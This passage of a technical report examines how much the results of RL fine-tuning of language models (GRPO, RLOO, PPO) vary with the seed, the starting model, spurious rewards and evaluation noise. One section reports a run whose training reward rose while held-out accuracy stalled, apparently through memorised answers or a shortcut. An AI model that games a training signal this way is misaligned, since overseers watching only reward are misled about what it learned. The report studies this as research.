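The policy with two actions and one weight, from the start of the report, shows why this argument is only partly right. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, the average squared gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If the reward also varies for reasons unrelated to the choice of action, that variation adds noise to each update in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the noise is about five times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. But the average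 update toward the better action is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward, which is about 25 times smaller. A concentrated policy therefore takes smaller steps, which makes sudden damage less likely, but each step has more noise relative to the average update.

### How often a prompt gives a signal

A pretrained model's success on some attempts is a stronger reason than concentration to expect stable training. A pretrained model often solves a suitable problem within a few attempts, whereas a network with random weights that chose uniformly among 32,000 tokens would produce a given three-token answer about three times in 100 trillion attempts.

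In GRPO, a prompt gives a signal only if its group contains both correct and incorrect answers. As Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, show, if each of $G$ answers is correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p^G$ is the chance that all the answers are correct and $(1-p)^G$ the chance that all are wrong. Drawing answers one at a time, it takes an average of $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ attempts to get at least one of each.

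| Success rate $p$ | Signal with 8 answers | Signal with 16 answers | Signal with 64 answers | Average attempts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% | 5.25 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 1,000 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99.9% of the time gives a signal as rarely as one it solves 0.1% of the time.

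The strength of the signal also depends on the balance of outcomes. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) covers versions of GRPO that have no KL penalty and reward a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1. It proves that the size of the gradient from one prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a fraction $q$ of the answers is correct, that standard deviation is $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 1 when half are correct and 0.48 when only one of 16 is.

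This premise holds less well on hard problems, even for a specialized model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with eight answers per prompt. Early in training, the share of prompts with only wrong answers peaked near 95%. Late in training, about 20% of prompts still had only wrong answers, while up to 40% had only correct ones. The share of generated answers that contributed to the gradient never exceeded 60%.

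Developers can drop the hardest prompts, but then the model can't learn to solve them. Li and colleagues instead moved attempts from easy prompts to hard ones, giving some as many as 93 attempts. This raised the share of answers with a nonzero gradient by 20–40% and improved average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points.

Two runs with different seeds may learn a similar amount in total even though the hard problems they learn from are almost completely different. Suppose a training set contains 5,000 problems that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, and the model answers each one 16 times. About 79 of them will give a signal in one pass, with a standard deviation of about 9 between seeds, but two runs will on average have only one or two of those problems in common.

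### Coverage theory

The same idea underlies a theoretical limit on how cheaply reinforcement learning can improve a model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define the *coverage coefficient* as

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and the supremum takes the largest ratio over all prompts and answers. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model before a good one appears by chance. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs a number of samples at least of the order of

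$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

For a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is 5 when the starting model succeeds 20% of the time and about 960 when it succeeds 0.1% of the time, both close to $1/p$. At a success rate of one in a million, the ratio is only about 21,600, far below $1/p$, because the penalty keeps the policy from moving far enough to solve the problem reliably. The coefficient is the largest such ratio, so a single very hard prompt can determine it.

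Good coverage is necessary to keep computation low. When coverage is poor, an algorithm that deliberately seeks informative answers can still learn from few reward measurements, but it may need a great deal of computation to find those answers. Reducing the number of measurements matters when people provide the rewards and each judgment is expensive. The theory assumes a simplified model, equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. Under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores in several stages can rely on coverage of individual tokens, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole answers.

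*The Coverage Principle* (2025) explains why pretraining would provide coverage. It proves that learning to predict the next token also tends to put probability on good answers, and that this coverage generalizes faster than the prediction loss. A model's loss can therefore be a poor predictor of how well reinforcement learning will work on it.

Neither theory predicts how much final scores vary between seeds. Together with the signal calculation, they suggest that sampling luck should matter little on problems the starting model often solves and much more on problems it almost never solves.

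### One reward per answer

When a language model writes a single answer that a fixed checker scores, the environment adds no randomness and the task reward comes only at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore argued that the whole answer can count as one action. If so, REINFORCE should do as well as vanilla policy gradient, which treats each token as a separate action. REINFORCE's win rates were 0.3 to 3 points higher, which supports the claim for the short answers they tested.

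Giving every token the same credit becomes more wasteful as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and any error makes the task fail. The agent succeeds 36% of the time. A failed attempt contains fewer than two errors on average, yet training penalizes all 50 calls equally. Training still reinforces correct calls on average, because they are more common in successful attempts, but it needs many attempts to distinguish them from errors. Tools can also return different results for the same action, so the environment is no longer predictable.

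A critic could in principle identify which part of a long answer went wrong. GRPO and RLOO became popular partly because they avoid training a critic, but Shan and colleagues reintroduced one in Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), which uses a generative critic to score an answer in segments of about 120 tokens. They trained models on mathematics problems with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Method | Critic | Runs | Average score on six benchmarks |
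|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 3 | 49.96% |
| VC-PPO | Standard | 3 | 50.85% |
| GenAC | Generative | 1 | 51.90% |

The evidence that GenAC differs from the other two is weaker than Shan and colleagues suggest by calling it clearly distinct. If GenAC's runs vary as much as VC-PPO's, its lead of 1.05 points is about twice the standard error. With only four runs in total, a difference has to exceed four standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. GenAC also needs about 3.8 times as much computation per training step as GRPO.

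The differences between the methods are small, even though the answers are far longer than those in the 2024 experiments. Treating an answer as a single action seems an acceptable simplification for mathematics. Shan and colleagues did not test agents that use tools over many turns, where they expect a good critic to matter more.

VC-PPO and GenAC bring back the critic but avoid some problems of classic value functions. Both used $\lambda = 1$ in these experiments, so the critic supplied only a baseline and the policy learned from the final reward. An inaccurate baseline makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it. The choice of $\lambda = 1$ also fits the earlier finding that relying on a critic's estimate of future rewards hurts performance.

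### Small updates

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. For the four models that trained on their own newly generated answers, the range was 68.5% to 86%.

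The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. Two runs with different seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. The seed therefore only partly determines which weights change.

Later work traced much of the apparent sparsity to rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that most weights do receive gradients, but that a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 before its stored value changed, which would take about 80 steps in the same direction at a typical step size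 of 0.000001. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights that accumulates these small changes.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement with a test suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR. Most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning remained under the corrected test, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found it again across several algorithms. The measurements show that most weights move very little, not that training leaves most of them out.

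The starting model also affects which weights visibly change. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other groups had trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either model of a pair changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. Rotating the starting model's weights without changing its outputs removed the extra overlap. This suggests that pretraining influences later updates, although two runs can change the same weight by different amounts.

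Small changes to the weights are weak evidence of stability. Developers choose low learning rates partly because higher ones destabilize training, so small updates may be a precaution against brittleness. A small change in weights can also produce a large change in behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 86% of the weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though the model learned to write long chains of reasoning over more than 8,000 training steps.

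A more direct measure is how far the policy's probabilities move. Zhu and colleagues show that each update on fresh data from the current policy can change the policy only by a limited KL divergence, even without an explicit KL penalty. Many small updates can still add up to a large change. Ahmadian and colleagues also used a KL penalty to pull the policy back towards the starting model. They considered it crucial for keeping the text coherent, but many RLVR systems omit it.

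Asynchronous training weakens the premise further. When separate machines generate the answers, the policy may have moved several steps by the time an answer is ready for training. The argument for small, safe steps depends on fresh data, and off-policy updates can cause training to collapse even from a strong pretrained model.

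## Experiments that vary the starting model

If pretraining makes reinforcement learning stable, less pretraining should make it less stable. The cleanest test is to stop one model's pretraining at different points and apply the same reinforcement learning to each version. Comparing models from different developers is easier, but they differ in data, size and fine-tuning all at once.

### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

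Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints during training. They ran GRPO from each checkpoint on grade-school math word problems, with 32 answers per prompt. A correct final answer earned the full reward, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems.

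After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% with some seeds, but other seeds brought no improvement at checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens. From about 10 billion tokens on, these failures stopped, and reinforcement learning alone matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. That is half of the roughly 20 billion tokens that a common rule for compute-efficient training recommends for a model of this size.

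The argument for pretraining predicts this pattern, and the design supports a causal reading because the amount of pretraining changed while the architecture, the mix of text and the reinforcement learning stayed the same. The pretraining learning rate also changed, but on the published schedule it fell by less than a tenth between 4 and 10 billion tokens, so it is an unlikely explanation.

There is less evidence on how often runs fail. A companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the researchers ran four seeds at the early checkpoints and reported the best one, so the 18% is a maximum. If two of the four runs had reached 18% and the other two had stayed at 2%, the average would be 10%.

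Four seeds per checkpoint are too few to establish a failure rate. Suppose three of four runs failed at one checkpoint and none of four failed at a later one. If the true failure rate were the same at both, all three failures would occur at the earlier checkpoint about 7% of the time. Four successes in four runs are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The evidence that earlier checkpoints fail more often is stronger than any single comparison suggests, because failures appeared at several early checkpoints and apparently at none of the later ones. Still, all the checkpoints come from one pretraining run of one small model, and the failures come from one kind of task.

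### Two runs with the same training reward

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues compare a good and a bad seed at the 4-billion-token checkpoint. The two runs had nearly identical training reward throughout, but their rewards on held-out problems separated midway, and the bad run reached only 0.10. On GSM8K, the bad run's accuracy hardly rose, and its pass@32 (the probability that at least one of 32 answers is correct) fell.

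If a model formats every answer properly and solves a fraction $q$ of the problems, its average reward is

$$0.1\,(1-q) + q = 0.1 + 0.9q$$

An accuracy of 18% would give a reward of 0.26, while a model that formats every answer correctly but solves nothing gets 0.10. This partial credit can stall learning in GRPO. At first, some answers to a prompt are well formatted and others aren't, so the model learns the format. Once all 32 answers are well formatted but wrong, they all get 0.10 and the prompt provides no further signal.

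That can't be the whole explanation, because the bad run did about as well as the good one on the training problems. Format alone can earn a reward of at most 0.1, so if both training rewards rose above that, the bad run must have been solving some of the problems. The runs made ten passes through the data, so the model may have memorized answers or found a shortcut that didn't work on new problems. The companion post also suggests that the model sometimes learns superficial patterns.

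The bad run seems to have received rewards for correct answers and learned the wrong thing from them. A long wait for the first success, which explains many failures in classic reinforcement learning, is an unlikely cause because each batch contained 16,384 answers (32 for each of 512 prompts). Even if only one answer in 1,000 were correct, the first batch would contain about 16 correct answers. Someone who watched only the training reward would not have noticed that the model was learning the wrong thing.

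Bansal and colleagues also tested whether more answers per prompt help when correct ones are rare. They trained OLMo2 1B, an openly released model, with either 5 or 64 answers per prompt on problems it had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 16 gives a signal 28% of the time with 5 answers and 98% of the time with 64. With the rarer signal from 5 answers, the model learned more slowly per problem but reached similar final accuracy. The hard problems were a stand-in for an early checkpoint, so the test doesn't show whether more answers would have prevented the bad seed's poor result.

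### The kind of pretraining

On MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning from the checkpoints helped less. According to the companion post, it added 5 to 10 percentage points but never matched supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to the pretraining. First, they trained a larger model, with 4 billion weights, on the same text. It started from a higher score, but reinforcement learning added no more to its score than to the small model's. Second, they kept the small model and mixed 10 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics, into its pretraining text. Reinforcement learning then produced a substantially larger gain and matched supervised fine-tuning.

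Because the researchers chose what to add, the result is good evidence that relevant knowledge in the starting model causes larger gains. The extra text also made pretraining a fifth longer, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the amount. The result is also about average gains, so it doesn't show whether the added mathematics would have made the seeds at 4 billion tokens give similar results, which is the question that matters most for brittleness.

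Among all these models, those with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This fits the coverage theory of Foster and colleagues, in which the resources needed for learning depend on how often the starting model produces a good answer.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on worked solutions leaves less to discover through reinforcement learning.

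The starting model also matters for agents that act over many steps. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared agents for tasks such as using websites and tools. At each step of a recorded demonstration, the agent tried alternative actions, then trained on what happened next. On tasks where a program could check success, reinforcement learning reached substantially higher performance from these models than from models that had only imitated the demonstrations. This too is a difference in performance level rather than in the spread between seeds. Outright failure also depends on the starting model. A 2-billion-weight model in the WinDOM experiments failed without prior fine-tuning, and runs that started from unsuitable fine-tuned checkpoints collapsed.

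### How well a model is matched to a task

Several results from research on language models would be surprising in games or robotics, such as successful training on a single example or with wrong rewards. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed that these results depend on how capable the model already is at the task, which they call *model–task alignment*.

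They measure alignment by pass@k. For each problem, the model writes $n$ answers, of which $c$ are correct, and the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ include no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is $1 - 3003/12870$, or about 77%, although a single answer is right only 12.5% of the time.

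Wu and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), SynLogic (a set of logic puzzles) and Operation (a part of the reasoning test KOR-Bench). A random reward does not depend on the answer, an incorrect reward is higher for wrong answers, and a format reward depends only on the layout.

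| Model and test | Alignment | Before | Correct reward | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | Strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama, MATH500 | Weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
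| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary RLVR with correct rewards helped in every case, including those where the model began with almost no ability. Qwen gained 41 points on SynLogic, even though early batches often contained no prompt to which it gave both right and wrong answers.

The surprising methods mostly needed strong alignment between the model and the task. Training Qwen on one randomly chosen mathematics problem raised its MATH500 score to 58.7%, but training it on one logic puzzle left it at 0.8% on SynLogic. Learning only from wrong answers, by making them less likely, brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic. Learning only from correct answers worked on both, bringing it to 70.3% on MATH500 and 24.8% on SynLogic. Using the model's own most common answer as the label raised its score by 21 points on MATH500 and 0.3 points on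 SynLogic.

The division is less clear than Wu and colleagues present it. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by almost 9 points despite weak alignment. On Counterfactual, another part of KOR-Bench where they classify Qwen's alignment as strong, the incorrect reward lowered its score by 4 points. Before training, Qwen's ordinary accuracy was 17.2% on Counterfactual and 45.2% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks where they classify its alignment as weak. Pass@k and ordinary accuracy evidently rank the tasks differently, so the classification depends on which measure is used.

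This is a correlation across a small set of model-task pairings. Qwen and Llama differ in far more than their alignment with mathematics, and so do arithmetic-like puzzles and logic grids. Showing causation would require raising a single model's alignment with one task, as Bansal and colleagues did with extra mathematics, and then repeating the training with wrong rewards over several seeds.

A rival explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. When given the first 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the benefit of wrong rewards mainly to such contamination. On newly generated calculation problems, which Qwen could not have seen, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that these rewards activate memorized answers, and traces the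 effect to particular layers of the network. Wu and colleagues answer that random rewards helped on Operation, where neither model could complete any question from its opening. Contamination may well add to the gains on MATH500, but it doesn't seem necessary for a gain.

### Training on random rewards

Random rewards are a useful test for brittleness. Because they contain no information about the answers, any change in accuracy comes from chance or from a bias in the algorithm.

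Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards generally did not help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

The researchers traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and was right 60.9% of the time when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

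Shao and colleagues tested whether the code helped or just appeared more often on easier problems by making the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. In another test, they rewarded well-formatted answers only if the answers contained no Python, and the benefit of the format reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers without Python still raised the MATH-500 score. The habit of writing Python therefore causes only part of the gain in this model. Other models plausibly lack the habit because of their pretraining, but this part of the argument rests on comparing model families.

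With random rewards, the average advantage of every answer is zero, so the expected gradient on fresh data is also zero. Shao and colleagues propose that random rewards can still strengthen a habit because the upper limit of GRPO's clip favours common tokens over rare ones. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with probability 0.05 gets no further push upwards once it passes 0.06. A token with probability 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains it.

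The lower limit has the opposite effect on rare tokens, because it stops their probability from being pushed further down. The two effects don't cancel exactly. Tokens reach the upper limit sooner because a 20% rise in probability is a smaller step in log-probability (0.18) than a 20% fall (0.22). *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random rewards with equal limits made the policy more concentrated in three model families. The bias is thus general, but whether it helps depends on whether the model's most common behaviors are good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the policy is.

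The clip does nothing if the model makes only one update per batch, because the old and new policies are then identical, so clipping can be switched on in the code without having any effect (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). Shao and colleagues removed the clip from the code in one experiment, and in two others changed the batch sizes so that it never acted. None of the three versions gave a reliable gain in 650 steps. Runs without clipping varied greatly between seeds, and some improved or got worse by chance.

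Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and other algorithms. With GRPO, accuracy rose under one seed and fell under another. PPO also changed accuracy considerably. RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip, left accuracy roughly unchanged under random rewards and improved it when the rewards were correct. The researchers then built a problem without a language model, in which an agent chooses between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, whereas REINFORCE had no bias towards either action.

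Both groups thus attribute the effect to GRPO's shortcuts, but they disagree about how dependable it is. Shao and colleagues saw improvement with all four nonzero reward probabilities they tried, after an initial period of random movement. A small bias combined with large noise could produce both results, because runs with different seeds would often move in opposite directions early in training but mostly in the same direction later. Suppose each update moves a habit in the favoured direction by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 10. After 25 updates, the total has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 50, so about 31% of runs have moved the wrong way. After 400 updates, the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is 200, so about 2% have.

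This doesn't explain why unclipped GRPO was erratic in one set of experiments while unclipped RLOO was steady in the other. When the expected gradient is zero, the average over many seeds stays flat, but single runs can still drift, and how far they drift depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. Finding the cause would require running both algorithms with the same settings and many more seeds.

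The size of the gain is also in doubt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, nearly as much as training on random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers understated their models' starting scores, and that training should at least beat a better prompt. Part of the apparent learning may therefore be the model adopting a style that suits the test. Shao and colleagues, in their revised abstract of February 2026, give clipping as the main explanation and say such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

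The clipping experiments show a cause, because the reliable gain vanished when the researchers turned clipping off. They also complicate the argument that pretraining brings stability. A pretrained model has strong tendencies, and an algorithm can amplify one of them regardless of the reward. On Qwen2.5-Math, this may produce a 20-point gain unrelated to the method being tested, which is larger than most of the differences researchers try to measure.

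## How much results differ between seeds when language models are fine-tuned

The test can cause more variation in a language model's score than the training seed does, so researchers have to estimate the test's noise before attributing differences to the seed.

### Noise from the test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine openly released reasoning models 20 times each. They changed only the seed for sampling answers and did not retrain the models, so all the variation in a model's 20 scores is evaluation noise. A single model's scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40.

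One question out of 30 is worth 3.3 points, so two lucky answers raise the score by almost 7. More generally, suppose a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and the test averages $m$ answers to each of $n$ questions. The standard deviation of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{m}}$$

Since $p_i(1-p_i)$ is never more than 0.25, the noise can't exceed $0.5/\sqrt{nm}$. The table gives this maximum in percentage points.

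| Answers per question | 30 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Developers have published AIME 2024 scores based on as few as 4 sampled answers per question and as many as 64.

Actual noise is usually below the maximum, because a model solves some questions almost every time and others almost never. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten evaluations. The standard deviation would be about the same if the model had a 50% chance of solving each of eight questions and always got the same result on each of the other 22.

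Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the spread as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but a standard deviation of 15 is above the maximum for a 30-question test, and the largest in their AIME 2024 results is 8.9. The 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst of 20 evaluations. For 20 draws from a normal distribution, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points would produce a gap of about 15 points.

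Even if the standard deviation of each score is only 5 points, the difference between one test of the old model and one test of the new model has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A new method that does nothing will therefore appear to gain 10 points or more about 8% of the time. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations on tests this small.

They also found differences that more sampling doesn't remove. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Running the same test on five computer clusters moved it by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of the variation between clusters is sampling noise. With ten evaluations on each cluster, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by about 5 points even on identical hardware. The hardware probably has some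 effect, but less than 8 points.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, several gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. The developers of the Open-RS models, which start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the new tests, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. The largest gain, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of 2.9 points. DeepScaleR, which has the same starting model, reached 37.0%, which is 3.2 standard errors above the starting model's score.

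Ten evaluations of DeepScaleR all used the single model its developers released, so they measure only how good that model is. Finding out how well the training method would do a second time requires repeating the training.

### Repeated training runs

Three sets of experiments from 2026 repeated RLVR training with different seeds. In one, Shan and colleagues compared GRPO and VC-PPO. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, trained two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill with GRPO and with their own method, VEPO, which adds a bonus for spreading probability over different correct answers. Both groups report the average score across the same six mathematics benchmarks. Shan and colleagues used 16 answers per question, and Fu, Lin and colleagues used 32.

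Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, trained a vision-language model with 2 billion weights to click the right button or menu item, given a screenshot and an instruction. They tested it on held-out screenshots from their own collection and on two external benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G.

| Experiment | Model and method | Test | Runs | Score | Standard deviation between runs | Estimated evaluation noise |
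|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 50.0 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, VC-PPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 50.9 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B, GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 48.4 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B, VEPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
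| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 58.9 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B, VEPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 3 | 61.1 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Li Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B, GRPO | Own screenshots | 3 | 76.5 | About 0.5 (range 0.9) | None |
| Li Chen and colleagues | The same three runs | ScreenSpot-Pro | 3 | 55.7 | About 0.4 (range 0.6) | None |
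| Li Chen and colleagues | The same three runs | OSWorld-G | 3 | 54.5 | About 0.2 (range 0.4) | None |

The last three standard deviations are estimated by dividing the range of three runs by 1.7, because the range of three normally distributed results averages 1.7 standard deviations. Each score in those rows comes from one of the three runs.

The noise estimates for the mathematics tests come from the standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for similar models on the same six benchmarks. For a model with 7 billion weights that had also gone through reinforcement learning from a base model, a single evaluation had standard deviations of 2.9, 2.7, 4.5, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7 points. With 16 answers per question, the noise in the average of the six is

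$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\frac{2.9^2+2.7^2+4.5^2+1.1^2+1.3^2+1.7^2}{16}} \approx 0.27$$

Subtracting the variance due to evaluation noise from the variance of Shan and colleagues' GRPO runs leaves a seed effect of $\sqrt{0.40^2-0.27^2}$, or about 0.3 points. The same calculation for Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs leaves 0.35 to 0.4 points. These figures are rough because the models and sampling settings differ, but evaluation noise plausibly makes up a quarter to a half of the variance in these small spreads.

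Scores on individual benchmarks vary more between runs than the average does. The three GRPO runs of Shan and colleagues averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%, but on AIME 2024 they scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6%. The standard deviation of those scores is 1.2 points, and test noise alone can produce up to 2.3 points with 16 answers to each of 30 questions. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics problems, the runs scored 42.1%, 44.2% and 42.6%. The standard deviation was 1.1 points, but test noise can't exceed about 0.8, so the runs probably do differ somewhat in ability on Minerva. Runs that did better on one benchmark did worse on another, so the differences partly cancel out in the average.

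Li Chen and colleagues avoided sampling noise by having the model always choose its most likely token. When they repeated the test on three different graphics processors, the model got 278 of 510 questions right on OSWorld-G and 852 of 1,530 on ScreenSpot-Pro every time. The differences between their runs must therefore come from training. Their seed also selected which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, which a seed does not usually do.

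Two details weaken the result. First, Li Chen and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on external benchmarks. If they chose separately for each seed, this would narrow the spread, because the best of ten independent draws varies about 0.6 times as much as a single draw. Second, they state that the spread between seeds is smaller than their best model's lead over the alternatives on every benchmark, but on their own screenshots, that model and its counterpart without reinforcement learning both scored 76.5%.

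### Using the same seeds for both methods

Fu and colleagues trained GRPO and VEPO on the same three seeds, so they could compare the methods seed by seed. VEPO scored higher by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller model, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points on the larger one.

These leads vary less than the scores. If runs with the same seed were unrelated, the leads on the smaller model would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.46^2+0.60^2}$, or 0.76 points, but it was only 0.17. Unrelated runs would give leads this consistent on both models about 3% of the time. Seeds that gave GRPO higher scores therefore seem to have done the same for VEPO, perhaps because both methods saw the prompts in the same order.

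This contrasts with the robot experiments of Bjorck and colleagues, in which runs that shared their initial weights and first experience were no more alike than other runs. If the pattern in language models holds up, researchers could detect smaller improvements by giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the differences. However, three seeds per model are weak evidence for that advice. Fu and colleagues also describe VEPO's 50.6 inconsistently, as the result of the original run in one place and as the mean of three in another.

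### Comparison with robots

A standard deviation of 0.4 on a score of 50 is less than 1%, whereas PPO's standard deviation on HalfCheetah was a third of its mean. Dividing each standard deviation by the improvement from training would be a fairer comparison, because a simulated robot's policy starts with random weights and gets nearly all its score from reinforcement learning, while a language model already has much of its score from pretraining.

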